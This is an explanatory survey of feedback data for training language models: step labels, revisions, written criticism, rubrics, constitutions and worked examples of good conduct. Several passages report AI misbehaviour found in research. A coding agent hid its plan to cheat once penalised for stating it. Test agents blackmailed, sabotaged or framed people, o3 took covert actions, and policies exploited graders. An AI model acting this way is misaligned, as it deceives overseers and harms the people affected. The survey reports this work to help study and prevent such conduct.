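In a ten-step solution, the first error can be in any step, or there may be no error, so marking it provides up to 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from a pairwise comparison. A written comment can provide more, but only a model that can interpret the comment can learn from it.

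### Marks on steps

OpenAI released PRM800K, the best-known set of step labels, in 2023 with the paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Annotators read a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious failures, OpenAI mostly chose solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

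The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the chance that each step is correct. They then used the model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. Its picks were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also did better in smaller controlled experiments.

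Annotators who stop at the first mistake save time and don't have to decide how to mark the steps that depend on it. Steps 7 to 10 of the refund calculation are valid arithmetic on a wrong number, so annotators could reasonably mark them correct or incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives this ambiguity as its reason for defining the label as the position of the first error.

Most prose has no numbered steps, so annotators mark spans of text instead. The annotators for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) marked irrelevant passages and factual errors in long answers, and each type of error had its own reward model.

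Few developers can pay for labels on that scale, so most now generate them automatically. Math-Shepherd, a widely copied method, has a model complete the solution several times from the end of each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed after step 5 and only one of eight after step 6, step 6 is probably wrong. Labelling all ten steps this way takes 80 completions. The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. A strong model may correct the miscounted days and still reach the right answer, which makes a wrong step look sound, while a weak one may fail even after a correct step.

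Newer methods take less work. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how much each step raises the model's probability for the right answer relative to a tempting wrong one. It generates no completions and takes over 80% less time and computation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to judge every step and then the whole solution, but rewards it only for the final verdict. The step judgments still become usable because checking the steps helps the grader get the verdict right. *SPRM* (2026) also starts from final results and estimates how much each step contributes to success.

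All these labels depend on a known final answer, so they can't be used to mark steps in tasks without one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that automatic labels can be less reliable than human or model judgments, although filtering for consensus helps.

A process reward model can choose among finished answers or supply rewards during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the reward for step *t* as

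$$r_t = \log q_t$$

where *q* is the estimated chance that the step is correct. A step rated 95% likely to be correct costs 0.05 points and one rated 10% costs 2.3, so the penalty falls mainly on the mistake. But every step costs something unless the grader is certain, and the total therefore also favours solutions with fewer steps. The textbook warns of a more general danger, that a policy may learn to write steps that look plausible instead of steps that are valid. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise considers it problematic to rely on these scores as the main reward, because policies learn to exploit the grader's systematic errors.

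### Corrections

An edited answer gives the model a bad version and a better one to learn from. Ideally, the two differ only in the flaws that were corrected, and not also in length, tone and layout.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs by having one model revise another's answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. In one example, the Llama model counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added an unnecessary remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

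They compared these pairs with three other kinds of pairs, using the same prompts. The gains below are in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each gain is an average over 18 checkpoints, using whichever of five training methods suited the data best.

| Chosen answer and rejected answer | Shared tokens | Gain, June version | Gain, August version |
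|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision, model's original | 43% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Better and worse of the model's own answers | 39% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Better and worse of other models' answers | 18% | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer, model's own | 24% | 0.5 | 2.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both the first row and the last, so the writer's skill can't explain the difference between those rows. With the fresh answers, DPO lowered the average score on both versions. The revisions were not very minimal, though, since they shared only slightly more tokens with the originals than two independent answers from the same model shared with each other. On a second benchmark, with an AI judge, pairs of the model's own answers gave the largest gain.

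The training method mattered as well. DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the two answers widens, even if both become less likely. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) also controls which way each answer moves. If *s* is β times the log ratio that DPO uses, the version called APO-zero minimises

$$-\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}) + \sigma(s_{\text{rejected}})$$

which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. That is right only if the chosen answer is better than what the model already writes. About 80% of the chosen answers from other models came from weaker ones than the Llama model being trained, and imitating them could make it worse. For such data, APO-down minimises

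$$\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}) - \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

which makes both answers less likely, but the rejected one more so. APO-zero worked best for the revisions and APO-down for the other models' answers, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had predicted.

People can also write the edits. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 release includes about 14,000 answers that annotators edited in response to written feedback, so each record holds the original, the criticism and the corrected text. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited answer, pair it with the original, or train a separate model to make such edits. If an editor corrects the number of days in an answer and also tidies a sentence, the record doesn't show which change mattered more unless the comment explains it.

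### From comments to weights

The simplest way to use a comment is to have the model revise its answer, then train it to give the revised answer on the first try. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward to this method. The model answers, a critic comments, the model revises, and a checker or AI judge scores both attempts. Training then changes how likely the model is to give the revision when it sees only the original prompt, without the first attempt or the comment.

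The baseline subtracted from each revision's score has to be chosen carefully. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are. Ordinary GRPO would compare the revisions only with one another, so every advantage would be zero. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the first attempts, which gives each revision an advantage of 0.75.

Their other method trains the model to predict the critic's comment on its answer, alongside the usual reward. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed on its first attempt, without any comments.

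| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with comments between attempts | Learns from revisions | Predicts comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller and liar puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary-matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
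| Stories, scored out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Showing the model comments during training usually taught it to use comments, but not to solve problems without them. The wording of the comments also mattered, since replacing each one with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results. But the critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and some of the gain may come from the larger model's own knowledge. The gains were also much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems were less similar to the training problems.

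Comments can also train the grader. A grader that only has to name the better of two answers can be right half the time by guessing, whatever reasons it gives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reward the grader for writing criticism similar to a person's, and train a second model to estimate that reward where no human criticism exists. This means people don't have to write criticism for every training pair. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a follow-up, only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs have human criticism, all of it from HelpSteer3.

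Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert effort training on written feedback could save. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert. The improvement from training on the expert's score for every story, about 100,000 scores, served as the upper limit. When the small model graded the stories itself, training achieved 8% of that improvement before the expert's scores began to fall. When the grader was fine-tuned on the expert's written reviews and updated as the stories changed, training achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and all of it with three times fewer. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research and achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer reviews.

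A grader that learned only the expert's scores did much worse. The policy began to exploit it within 200 steps in every round, even though this grader was trained on as many labelled stories as the best grader trained on written reviews. Reviews without scores worked as well as reviews with them. This is good evidence that reducing criticism to a number discards information the grader needs, although the "expert" was a model and each method was run only once or twice.

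Putting criticism in the grader's prompt takes less compute than training the grader on it, but is less dependable. It worked in PrivacyAlign, where the privacy judge read people's reasons for each scenario. In Ye and Benton's tests, prompts built from expert reviews achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement, and for Haiku they did no better than the original grading prompt.

### When the model grades itself after reading feedback

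In the last method, the model rescores its own answer after reading the feedback, without needing a revision or a separate grader. Kleine Buening and colleagues used it with users' messages as the feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) applied it to programming, where the feedback was an error message, a failed test or one of the model's own successful attempts, and called it self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SDPO reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

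That result has not held up as evidence of better programming. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) that the model was trained and tested on the same problems, with only some of the test cases held back. They repeated the experiment, testing on separate problems, and tracked the change in accuracy over 200 steps.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
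| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO did improve results by 17 to 18 points on unseen test cases for the problems used in training, so it taught those problems rather than how to program. Training on one science subject also lowered the Qwen model's average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points. These results don't directly contradict those of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who tested on different tasks from the ones they trained on, but they are a reason to expect less from the method.

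In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct solution to a problem and measured how its token probabilities changed at the first mistake in its own wrong answer, compared with sound passages earlier in the answer. The solution made little difference at the mistake, and in some tests it made the wrong continuation more likely. Their explanation is that finding a mistake requires comparing two pieces of reasoning, which a model does not do when it only assigns probabilities to existing text.

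With written criticism from GPT-5.2, which saw the same correct solution, the probabilities instead shifted most at the mistake and away from the wrong continuation. Each comment had a quotation and a reason. The quotation mainly affected where the shift occurred. On logic puzzles, the shift away from the error was 0.62 standard deviations with both parts, 0.47 with the reason alone and 0.16 with the quotation alone, so an annotator who has time for only one would do better to write the reason. So far the training evidence comes from small runs, the largest with 320 puzzles and 100 steps.

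Good feedback doesn't guarantee improvement when a model is trained to match a version of itself that has been given the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that this training can settle on a worse policy than the best available, even when the feedback makes that version perform better. A developer who has a checker should keep its reward in the training and test the model on new problems.

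### Editing what a model has inferred

A system can state what it has inferred from people's choices and let them correct it, instead of asking them to write comments. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes such a system for moral dilemmas and films. A language model first lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. For each dimension, the system then finds the matching direction in its numerical representation of the options. After someone picks a film, the system can suggest that they like emotional depth and are indifferent to action, and they can reject or change each statement.

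In two preregistered experiments, about 900 people made 20 choices each. Restricting the preference model to the named dimensions, rather than to ten random ones, improved its predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For films, a standard statistical method for picking dimensions did equally well, so the names made the model easier to understand but not more accurate.

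Letting people remove wrong statements improved predictions of their choices by 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no measurable effect for films. Letting them change the strength of each statement added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People in the film experiment still clearly preferred the summaries that reflected their removals, so a person's approval of a stated preference is weak evidence that it is accurate. For answers from language models, the dimensions included conciseness and clarity but captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. Nobody tested these dimensions on people.

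### Expert time, wrong criticism and hidden reasoning

The smallest successful version of Ye and Benton's method started with 3,000 reviews and needed 1,500 more at each update. At 20 minutes per review, the first batch would take an expert 1,000 hours. Checking only some steps takes less time. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses labels placed at regular intervals, as a compromise between labelling every step and labelling only the result.

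Models write criticism quickly, but much of it is wrong. GPT-5.2, given the correct solution, quoted a sentence near a real mistake in 57 to 67% of wrong answers. Two small Qwen models did so in only 18 to 27%. These figures may overstate the critics' accuracy, because their instructions favoured reporting too many errors over missing some, and the measure did not count false alarms. A comment that wrongly blames step 4 of the refund calculation would teach the learner to distrust correct work. Song and colleagues' revision method partly protects against this, because a revision that follows bad advice usually fails the check. A model that learns to predict comments has no such protection and will copy the critic's mistakes.

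Penalising bad reasoning can also teach a model to hide it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes penalising a coding agent whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. Marking individual steps carries the same risk when the developer also relies on those steps to monitor the model. Marking only the working that a reader will see, such as the ten steps of the refund, and leaving the model's private reasoning out of the reward is safer.

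## Rubrics, written principles and worked examples of good conduct

The comment on step 6 of the refund calculation corrects one mistake. A developer could instead write down the rule behind the correction, that a tenant owes rent only for days in the flat, and apply it to every refund the model calculates. Training data can express a standard like this as a list of criteria, a set of general principles, or an example of someone meeting the standard.

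### From a list of criteria to a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader checks an answer against one by one. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, about ten for each. Each criterion describes something the next reply should or shouldn't do, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and is worth between −10 and +10 points.

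GPT-4.1 takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets it. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the most points a reply could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

A rubric for the landlord's letter might give +5 for the correct move-out date, +3 for telling the tenant how to contest the notice, and −4 for making a threat. A letter that gives the right date and makes a threat, but doesn't mention contesting, scores (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), or 1/8.

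With weights like these, good features can offset bad ones. A threatening letter that meets both positive criteria scores 4/8, while a polite one that gets only the date wrong scores 3/8. GRPO then magnifies the difference. If seven letters in a group of eight score 3/8 and the threatening one scores 4/8, the threatening letter gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it alone had passed a pass/fail test. A developer who would never accept a threat should give every threatening letter a score of zero.

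Partial credit is still the main reason to use rubrics for training. If a policy writes eight letters and all of them have the wrong date, a pass-or-fail checker fails them all, so the policy learns nothing from them. A rubric can still give the better letters higher scores.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, used rubric scores as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each medical or scientific question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The trained model scored roughly 30% higher on HealthBench than one trained on an AI judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. Having the grader give a single score based on the whole list worked slightly better than adding up separate scores for each criterion, but it hides how the grader weighed the criteria against each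 other.

Rubrics are also used in live products. *From Relevance to Utility* (Shi, 2026) describes a system for Tencent's Yuanbao Search that derives a rubric for each query. Some criteria state what the retrieved documents must provide, and others state what they must avoid. The system uses the rubric to label individual documents and to compute a reward for the whole set. Answer quality rose by 8.5% over the previous system, but several parts of the search engine changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics.

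### Writing and testing the criteria

Two readers should be able to check an answer against a criterion and reach the same result. They are likely to disagree about "shows empathy" but will probably agree about "acknowledges that the tenant has to find a new home." Experts should write their criteria before they see any model's answers, or they may just list what those answers contain. A second expert can then mark a sample of answers, and the first can rewrite or drop any criteria they disagree on.

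Comparing hypothetical answers helps rubric writers set the weights. For example, if the right date earns 5 points, and a letter with the right date and a threat should score lower than a letter with neither, the penalty for a threat has to be more than 5 points.

Criteria written in advance work better for checking whether work meets requirements than for judging its overall merit. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for open research problems before reading any AI-written papers about them. An AI grader using these rubrics agreed with all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had met the scientist's requirements for the direction of the research. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses that experts raised as reviewers, and the grader agreed with the experts on 80% of those. Coverage and agreement were lower still for judgments of quality and impact. One expert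 complained that a paper lacked a story, a flaw that is hard to anticipate when writing a list of requirements.

Because expert time is expensive, developers often have a model write the rubric. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write yes-or-no criteria in several roles, such as linguist and AI researcher, and then merge the lists. This should make the criteria more varied, but they all still come from the same model's knowledge.

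*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested whether expert guidance improves an AI judge of source quality by comparing a judge built with that guidance to two that used rubrics written by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The expert-guided judge came closest to the experts' consensus on every measure. However, its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores, so it was not a good substitute for them.

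A grader may also fail to apply a sound rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers, with some success, to predict AI judges' verdicts from the rubric text alone, without any answer. Part of this predictability is harmless, since most answers meet an easy criterion and fail a hard one. More worryingly, judges often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed either the answer or the criterion. A developer can run this reversal test on a few hundred items before training and drop the criteria to which the grader doesn't respond.

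During training, a policy can also learn behaviours that the grader rewards but the rubric never mentions. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, a 2025 paper on training with more than 10,000 rubrics, describes models that learned to open with a compliment to the user or to praise their own answer as thorough. The researchers added criteria that penalised both habits.

### Graders that prefer machine prose

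*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, September 2026) reports that AI graders can favour the wrong text even when no policy has been trained to fool them. The team removed one section, such as the introduction, from well-written computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge.

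When asked which version was better, the judges chose the AI text over the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The AI text scored higher every time with rubrics generated from a prompt that GPT-5.6 had written. Li and colleagues found that such rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results and reward a section for covering them. An introduction that summarised the whole paper therefore scored higher than one whose author had deliberately left things out.

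Their remedy assumes that the expert's text should score higher than the AI's. An optimising model receives the current instructions for writing rubrics, along with cases where the AI text scored higher, and revises the instructions to widen the expert's lead "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". On held-out papers, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the AI text's score fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics favour sections that stick to their purpose and contain well-chosen details.

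The researchers then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the human original scores 10. For papers, each model's score is its lowest on three successive rubrics.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

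Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had solved "AI slop", or fluent but poor machine prose, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence is 38 blind judgments by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. With only 18 judgments on papers, the true preference rate there could be as low as 65%. More importantly, the researchers didn't compare the trained model with an expert or a leading model in these judgments. The claim that it writes nearly as well as experts, or better than leading models, therefore depends entirely on the learned rubrics.

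The rubrics seem to measure something related to quality. Experts outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers but by only 0.37 on poorly written ones. If the scores reflected only human authorship, the two gaps should have been similar.

A policy can easily overfit a rubric. After one round of training on paper sections, one model scored 11.0 on the rubric it had trained on, above the human level. On a second rubric, it scored 7.0, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. Some drop was likely, because the researchers had designed the second rubric to expose the trained model's remaining weaknesses. Training on both rubrics brought the score on the second back to 10.4.

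The AI grader using the story rubric also missed a large change in style. Average sentence length grew from 13 words to 27 during training, while the human originals averaged 17. Adding a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

A good rubric also needs a capable grader. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B as a judge scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human-written ones. Li and colleagues partly attribute the small gain on Wikipedia to the training judge, a larger Qwen model.

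### What an example shows

Meta's method extracts criteria from examples of good writing. More commonly, developers train models to imitate such examples. Imitation needs no grader, and a skilled writer can show things that are hard to put into a rule, such as how to deliver bad news gently.

Imitation works less well in long tasks because its examples cover only the situations that skilled people get into. A lawyer's letter doesn't contain a wrong date, so a model trained on such letters has no example of how to recover from one. An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, and the first may put it in a situation that no example covers.

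Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain the expert's conduct, then trains the policy on that reward using the policy's own attempts. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same conduct. If every action earned zero, for example, anything the expert did would be optimal. The maximum-entropy version, from 2008, deals with this by assuming that better conduct is exponentially more likely, much as Jeon and colleagues do in their model of feedback. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, training changes the weight of feature *k* by

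$$\Delta w_k = \eta\left(\bar f_k^{\,\text{expert}} - \bar f_k^{\,\text{policy}}\right)$$

where each *f̄* is the average of the feature in the expert's or the policy's answers, and η is a small step size.

Examples of good answers don't identify which of their features make them good. Suppose 90% of lawyers' letters mention the tenant's right to contest the notice, but only 40% of the policy's letters do. Training raises the weight on that feature until the policy mentions the right as often as the lawyers do. If 90% of the lawyers also happen to print the date in bold, training raises the weight on bold dates too.

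Meta's procedure follows the same logic but uses written criteria instead of numerical weights. It also shares the weakness that differences between human and machine text may reflect habit as well as skill. The instruction to ignore superficial differences helps only if the optimising model can recognise them.

### Principles for every prompt

Unlike most HealthBench criteria, which apply to a single conversation, a principle is meant to apply to all conversations. Anthropic popularised training on principles with constitutional AI, which it introduced in December 2022. The first constitution contained 16 short instructions, including one to choose the less harmful response.

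Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trained a model in two stages. In the first, the model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers, and another model judged which answer in each pair better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these judgments and on people's choices of the more helpful answer. This stage therefore turned the principles into pairwise preference labels, with a model as the annotator, and the labels didn't record which principle the annotator had applied.

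OpenAI's deliberative alignment (December 2024) keeps more of the written policy in the training data. A model answers prompts with the relevant part of the policy in view, and its reasoning refers to that policy. A judge model that also sees the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, the judge scores the answer without seeing the reasoning, which lowers the risk of teaching the model to hide bad reasoning.

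In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research used this method to teach principles against covert actions such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and that awareness made covert actions less common. The drop may therefore overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

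A written criterion can supply far more information than a single preference label because it applies to many answers. Suppose a grader checks 10,000 letters for an explanation of how to contest the notice. Half the letters contain one, and the grader agrees with the criterion's author 90% of the time. Each mark then carries 0.53 bits of information about the author's verdict, so all the marks together carry about 5,300 bits. At the noise level estimated earlier, it would take about 15,000 comparisons to supply as much.

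Most of that information is available only to a reader who already knows what contesting a notice involves. If the grader matches the author only 75% of the time, each mark carries 0.19 bits. The grader may also make the same mistake every time. If it accepts any mention of a court as an explanation, it will misjudge every letter that mentions a court without giving an explanation, whereas a careless annotator would misjudge only a few letters.

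Recent standards leave even more to the reader's judgment. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

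In the landlord's case, a model trying to be faithful to intent and minimise harm has reason to write the firm letter the landlord asked for, but also to tell the tenant about the right to contest. A specific criterion would settle which value takes priority in this letter. Values can also cover letters nobody foresaw, but only if the model weighs those values as its developer would.

### Teaching the reasons along with the conduct

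*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of data meant to teach a model such judgment. The test consisted of fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, and the researchers trained copies of it on different datasets.

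| Training data | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the ethics | 30 | 3% |
| More examples that discuss the ethics | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

The first dataset contained only examples of good conduct in situations much like the test, but it helped little. Kutasov and colleagues produced answers that discussed the ethics by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception. They removed those instructions before training.

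The advice data looks least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma, the assistant only gives advice, and there are no tools to misuse. To make it, Claude wrote situations based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude then answered, reread the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of 1%.

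Separate audits showed a larger difference between the datasets. Training on dilemmas like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audit measures. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of conduct. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included dilemmas like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test may therefore improve a model's score while making that score a less reliable sign of misbehaviour elsewhere.

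Before any chat training, Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AI characters who behaved well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chat, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety prompts made behaviour on the test improve slightly faster.

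The researchers conclude that teaching reasons can work better than showing conduct alone. Their results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewriting step may have improved the advice in many other ways, and the advice differs from the agent dilemmas in subject as well as form. An experiment could isolate that effect better by keeping the decision in each answer and removing only the explanation. The researchers also warn that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

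Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cited incidents in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

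The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some datasets carried over to particular tests in older models and others didn't. Lindsey describes what often happens across many training efforts. Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so the recent incidents suggest that good results on fictional dilemmas don't guarantee good conduct in real work.

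Results from other developers are mixed too. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed around traits such as truthfulness improved scores on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, used their own data to reproduce the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

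### Who sets the standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a philosophical case for training on standards. It argues that people construct preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so a choice between two letters records a conclusion without the considerations behind it. Some values may also have no common scale. A person who cares about both honesty and kindness may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and a single reward score would impose one.

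Doctors and translators follow standards that come with their role, and they respect a client's wishes within those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should likewise follow norms suited to their social role, agreed on by everyone with a stake in that role.

People may be able to agree on principles even when their preferences conflict. If a landlord and a tenant want different letters, any average of their preferences disappoints at least one of them. Both might still accept that an assistant drafting legal notices must state the law correctly and must not threaten anyone, since either of them could receive such a notice. The tenant could then also object to a notice that breaks these rules, no matter who pays for the assistant.

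The obvious objection is that somebody has to write the norms. Norms for what doctors owe patients developed over centuries, but a general-purpose assistant may act as a lawyer, a friend and a secretary within one conversation, and there is no tradition for deciding which norms apply. Established roles can also be unfair to the people with least power in them. If a company writes the standard and chooses who counts as a stakeholder, calling the result a role doesn't make it legitimate. When norms conflict, someone also has to decide which matters more, and that decision again relies on preferences.

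But these objections are not a reason to use preference labels instead. Somebody also chooses the annotators, their instructions and the prompts. The resulting standard is stored in a reward model's weights, where outsiders can't read it. People can at least read a written standard, quote it and object to a particular sentence.

Developers have sometimes tried to involve the public in writing principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the statements with broad support across groups into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Selecting for broad support makes the document easier to defend, but it leaves out the contested questions, where a model most needs guidance.

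OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank answers to contested prompts and explain their rankings. Their judgments mostly agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec, adopted some and declined others, and released the data. The explanations make this data more useful than rankings alone for revising a standard, because they can show which sentence people object to.

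Participants in Anthropic's project largely determined the content of a constitution, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model. OpenAI's participants could instead affect models that many people use, but OpenAI decided which of their suggestions to accept. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI's participants supplied evidence about public opinion and had no authority over the outcome.

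## Choosing, combining and checking the data

After deciding whose standard a model should meet, a developer chooses which labels to pay for. Researchers have barely studied how to match labels to a task and a budget, as *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* points out, so the developer has to rely on partial evidence.

### Naming the property first

The developer should begin by naming the property the model lacks, in terms narrow enough for a label to show that it is missing. For example, "gives a lawful move-out date" is narrow enough, but "writes good letters" is too broad. The developer can then choose a kind of data by asking four questions in this order.

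1. Can a program or a document settle it? The move-out date needs a checker.
2. Can someone state it so that two readers reach the same verdict? "Explains how to contest the notice" belongs in a rubric.
3. Do the people it affects know more about it than the user does? Former tenants can judge how much a threat would frighten them.
4. Can people at least say which of two answers has more of it? Comparisons suit the choice between two lawful, complete letters that differ in tone.

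The order favours labels that are easier to verify, but it also encourages developers to replace the property they want with something a program can count. For example, if they measured a letter's politeness by counting the word "please", a policy trained on that count would learn to use the word even in letters that threaten the tenant.

| Data | What it reveals | Who produces it | Cost | Typical noise | Main failure |
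|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which answer people prefer | Crowdworkers, users | Low | Two people disagree on about a quarter of pairs | Style beats accuracy |
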